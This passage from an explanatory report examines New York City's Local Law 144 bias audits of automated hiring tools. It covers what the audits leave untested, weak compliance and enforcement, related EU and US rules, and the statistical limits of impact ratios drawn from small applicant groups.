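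Outsiders can still check the system without Meta's help by repeating the paired campaigns. If the hair-product ad again went mostly to Black users despite a housing label, that would suggest Meta had switched the system off or relaxed it.

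## Legally required bias audits and what they leave untested

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to every employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among applicants for jobs in the city, whereas the settlement with Meta bound only one company. Since July 2023, the city has required these employers to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish the results. New York was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial systems.

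### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model, but only one would need an audit.

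The auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. If the tool selects who advances, the ratio compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the ratio compares *scoring rates*, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

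The audit should normally use records of the tool's decisions about real applicants. Whether an employer may use other data depends on its past use of the tool.

| Employer's situation | Data pooled from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too few records | Allowed if the employer adds its own records | Allowed |
| Has enough records of its own | Allowed if the employer adds its own records | Not allowed |

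In New York City's bias audits, "test data" means any data other than records of real use. The city sets no standards for test data and lets the auditor decide how many records are enough, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and each category's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include that category's number of applicants and rate.

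Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 has met the law's requirements once it posts the result and notifies applicants, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

### Changes that an audit can miss

Employers that hire for different kinds of positions may share one audit. Suppose a vendor pools 49,500 applicants from each of two groups. Its tool selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. A warehouse company then adds 500 applicants from each group, of whom the tool selected 250 from group A and 150 from group B. The company's own ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio still rounds to 0.90. Pooling also hid gaps in the pymetrics records.

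A company that has never used the tool does not have to contribute any records, so its first audit may contain no data about its own applicants. Evidence about whether bias mitigation carries over to a new setting would be most useful at that stage.

The scoring rate can also hide a gap at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

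An audit remains valid for a year. The rule does not specify whether a new version of the model, a reworded prompt or a different cut-off requires a new audit sooner. Employers may also limit the data to one region or period if they explain why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

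The ratios the law requires do not cover age, so an audit need not detect age limits like those iTutorGroup allegedly used. The law also does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

### How few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with posted audits and 13 with the required notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

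The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not meet the city's definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about warehouses or shops.

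The posted results were very favourable. Some employers had posted the same report, which left 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios. Only nine of those ratios were below 0.8. Auditors had left out many other ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

### Why the posted results are a selected sample

Employers have a strong reason to post good audits and withhold bad ones. The researchers calculated that an employer could owe the city at most $547,500 a year for failing to comply. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Lawyers may therefore advise employers that leaving a bad audit off their websites is less risky than posting it.

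Posted audits could be misleading if employers with good results are more likely to post them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 50 of the audits include a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results post their audits and only one with a bad result does, then only one of the 21 public audits includes a ratio below 0.8, although half of all the audits do.

Several auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. One employer removed an audit with low ratios for two groups before the Cornell students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

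The interviews are too informal to give a failure rate. Selection may not be the only reason for the good results, since pooling can raise ratios and some tools may treat groups roughly equally. But the posted audits cannot show how common adverse impact is among the city's hiring tools, or whether it has declined since the law took effect.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

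Those 32 companies had all published audits, and the city had found them through lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. So the published ratios may be unreliable even among employers that had made some effort to comply. The review did not cover employers that had posted no audit.

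The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It had received few, but that is weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Applicants also have little way of knowing that an employer should have commissioned an audit.

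The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement in an earlier federal post. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. More enforcement could lead to more posted audits, but it would not change what they have to test.

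### Duties to test in Europe and the rest of the United States

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Its rules come closer than New York's to requiring tests for the setting where the software will be used. Article 10 requires training and test data for these systems to reflect the geographical and functional setting where the provider intends them to be used. Providers must also look for and correct bias, and monitor the systems after selling them.

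These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main requirements for hiring systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale by 2 September 2027.

The regulation also exempts systems already on the market for as long as their design stays the same. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to new employers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption handles transfer poorly, because a correction can fail when the applicants change even if the design stays the same.

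A useful change already in force allows providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first consider whether less sensitive or artificial data would do. Orrick points out that the provision does not require anyone to check for bias.

In the United States, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* contain the closest federal equivalent to a rule on local retesting. Under them, employers with more than 100 employees should determine at least once a year whether their selection process for each job has an adverse impact. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. In April 2025, President Trump had already directed federal agencies by executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Applicants can still sue for disparate impact themselves, as the plaintiffs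 in *Mobley v. Workday* are doing against a software vendor.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The ban gives employers a reason to test for bias but does not set a schedule or method. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 do not require tests either, but they make the quality, recency and scope of an employer's anti-bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A Californian employer that relied on a vendor's old pooled audit would therefore have a weaker defence than one that had recently tested the tool on its own applicants.

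### An impact ratio with 30 applicants per group

The main technical objection to testing every position is that many positions have few applicants. Suppose the warehouse company's tool assessed 30 applicants from each of two groups for one job, and recommended 15 from group A and 12 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths threshold.

To estimate the uncertainty, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is approximately

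√(1/12 − 1/30 + 1/15 − 1/30) = 0.29.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.80 / e^(1.96 × 0.29) to 0.80 × e^(1.96 × 0.29), or about 0.45 to 1.41. The result is therefore compatible with a tool that recommends group B less than half as often as group A, and with one that clearly favours group B.

A simple pass mark would produce many errors with groups this small. If the tool's true recommendation rate were 50% for both groups, one group's observed ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 38% of the time. If the true rates were 50% for group A and 30% for group B, a ratio of 0.6, the observed ratio would still be at least 0.8 about 18% of the time. With 300 applicants per group, each kind of error would occur less than 1% of the time.

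The city's rule includes a sample audit with groups about this size. Of 168 invented applicants, 28 are Hispanic and 32 are Black. The ratio for Black applicants compared with Hispanic applicants is 0.78, and the same calculation gives an interval from 0.50 to 1.21. The sample audit also includes ratios for groups of four people.

The 2% rule does not reliably exclude groups that are too small to give a reliable ratio. Four people are 2.4% of 168, so the auditor would have to include them. But in a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to give a reliable ratio. A minimum number of people would work better than a minimum percentage.

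### Whether to require local tests

The pymetrics records and the intensive-care experiment by Schrouff and colleagues are good evidence for testing each position and employer separately. In the experiment, a correction worked in some hospital units and backfired in others. Even a large pooled dataset cannot rule out such a failure at a particular employer.

Frequent tests would make the small-sample problem worse if employers treated each result as conclusive. Suppose the warehouse company hires for the same job every month, with 30 applicants from each group. Even if its tool treats the groups identically, at least one monthly ratio is almost certain to fall below 0.8 during the year. If the company instead pools the data, it will have 360 applicants per group by December and a fairly reliable result. But a real problem could affect applicants for most of a year before the company could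 be confident of it.

Small samples therefore justify pooling data only when the pool is chosen carefully. For example, an auditor could combine applications for the same job across months or similar workplaces and report a confidence interval with each ratio.

Missing demographic data are harder to deal with. Many applicants decline to state their race, and some employers never ask. Meta's compliance reviewer could use race estimated from surnames and ZIP codes, but New York City does not allow estimated demographics in its audits. This ban avoids errors from guessing people's race, but leaves fewer applicants to count. If only half of 60 applicants per group state their race, the auditor can again count only 30, and those who answer may differ from those who do not. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list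 data requirements and data reliability among the main challenges their firm, Eticas, met in building software for these audits.

Cost is a more serious objection for small employers than for large ones. Once an employer has its records in order, software can calculate ratios for 200 positions almost as easily as for one, but someone still has to collect the data, investigate low ratios and pay an independent auditor. Some employers may avoid the expense by giving up the tool. One told the Cornell researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefit depends on how fairly recruiters treat them without the tool.

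Most of the legal risk comes from publishing a bad result rather than from running the test. In the Workday case, attorney-client privilege protected bias tests that the company's lawyers had directed, and DLA Piper advises employers to have outside lawyers review their existing audits in the same way. An employer can therefore test locally and fix what it finds without immediately giving evidence to a potential plaintiff, but applicants and researchers would then learn nothing from the tests.

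Lawmakers could reduce that conflict by separating testing from publication. Local Law 144 has no central register, and each employer posts its own audit. If employers had to send every audit to the city, even unfavourable ones, officials could count how many tools fell short and publish the totals without naming anyone. The city would also have to stop employers from deciding for themselves that their tools are exempt, or the register would have the same gaps as their websites.
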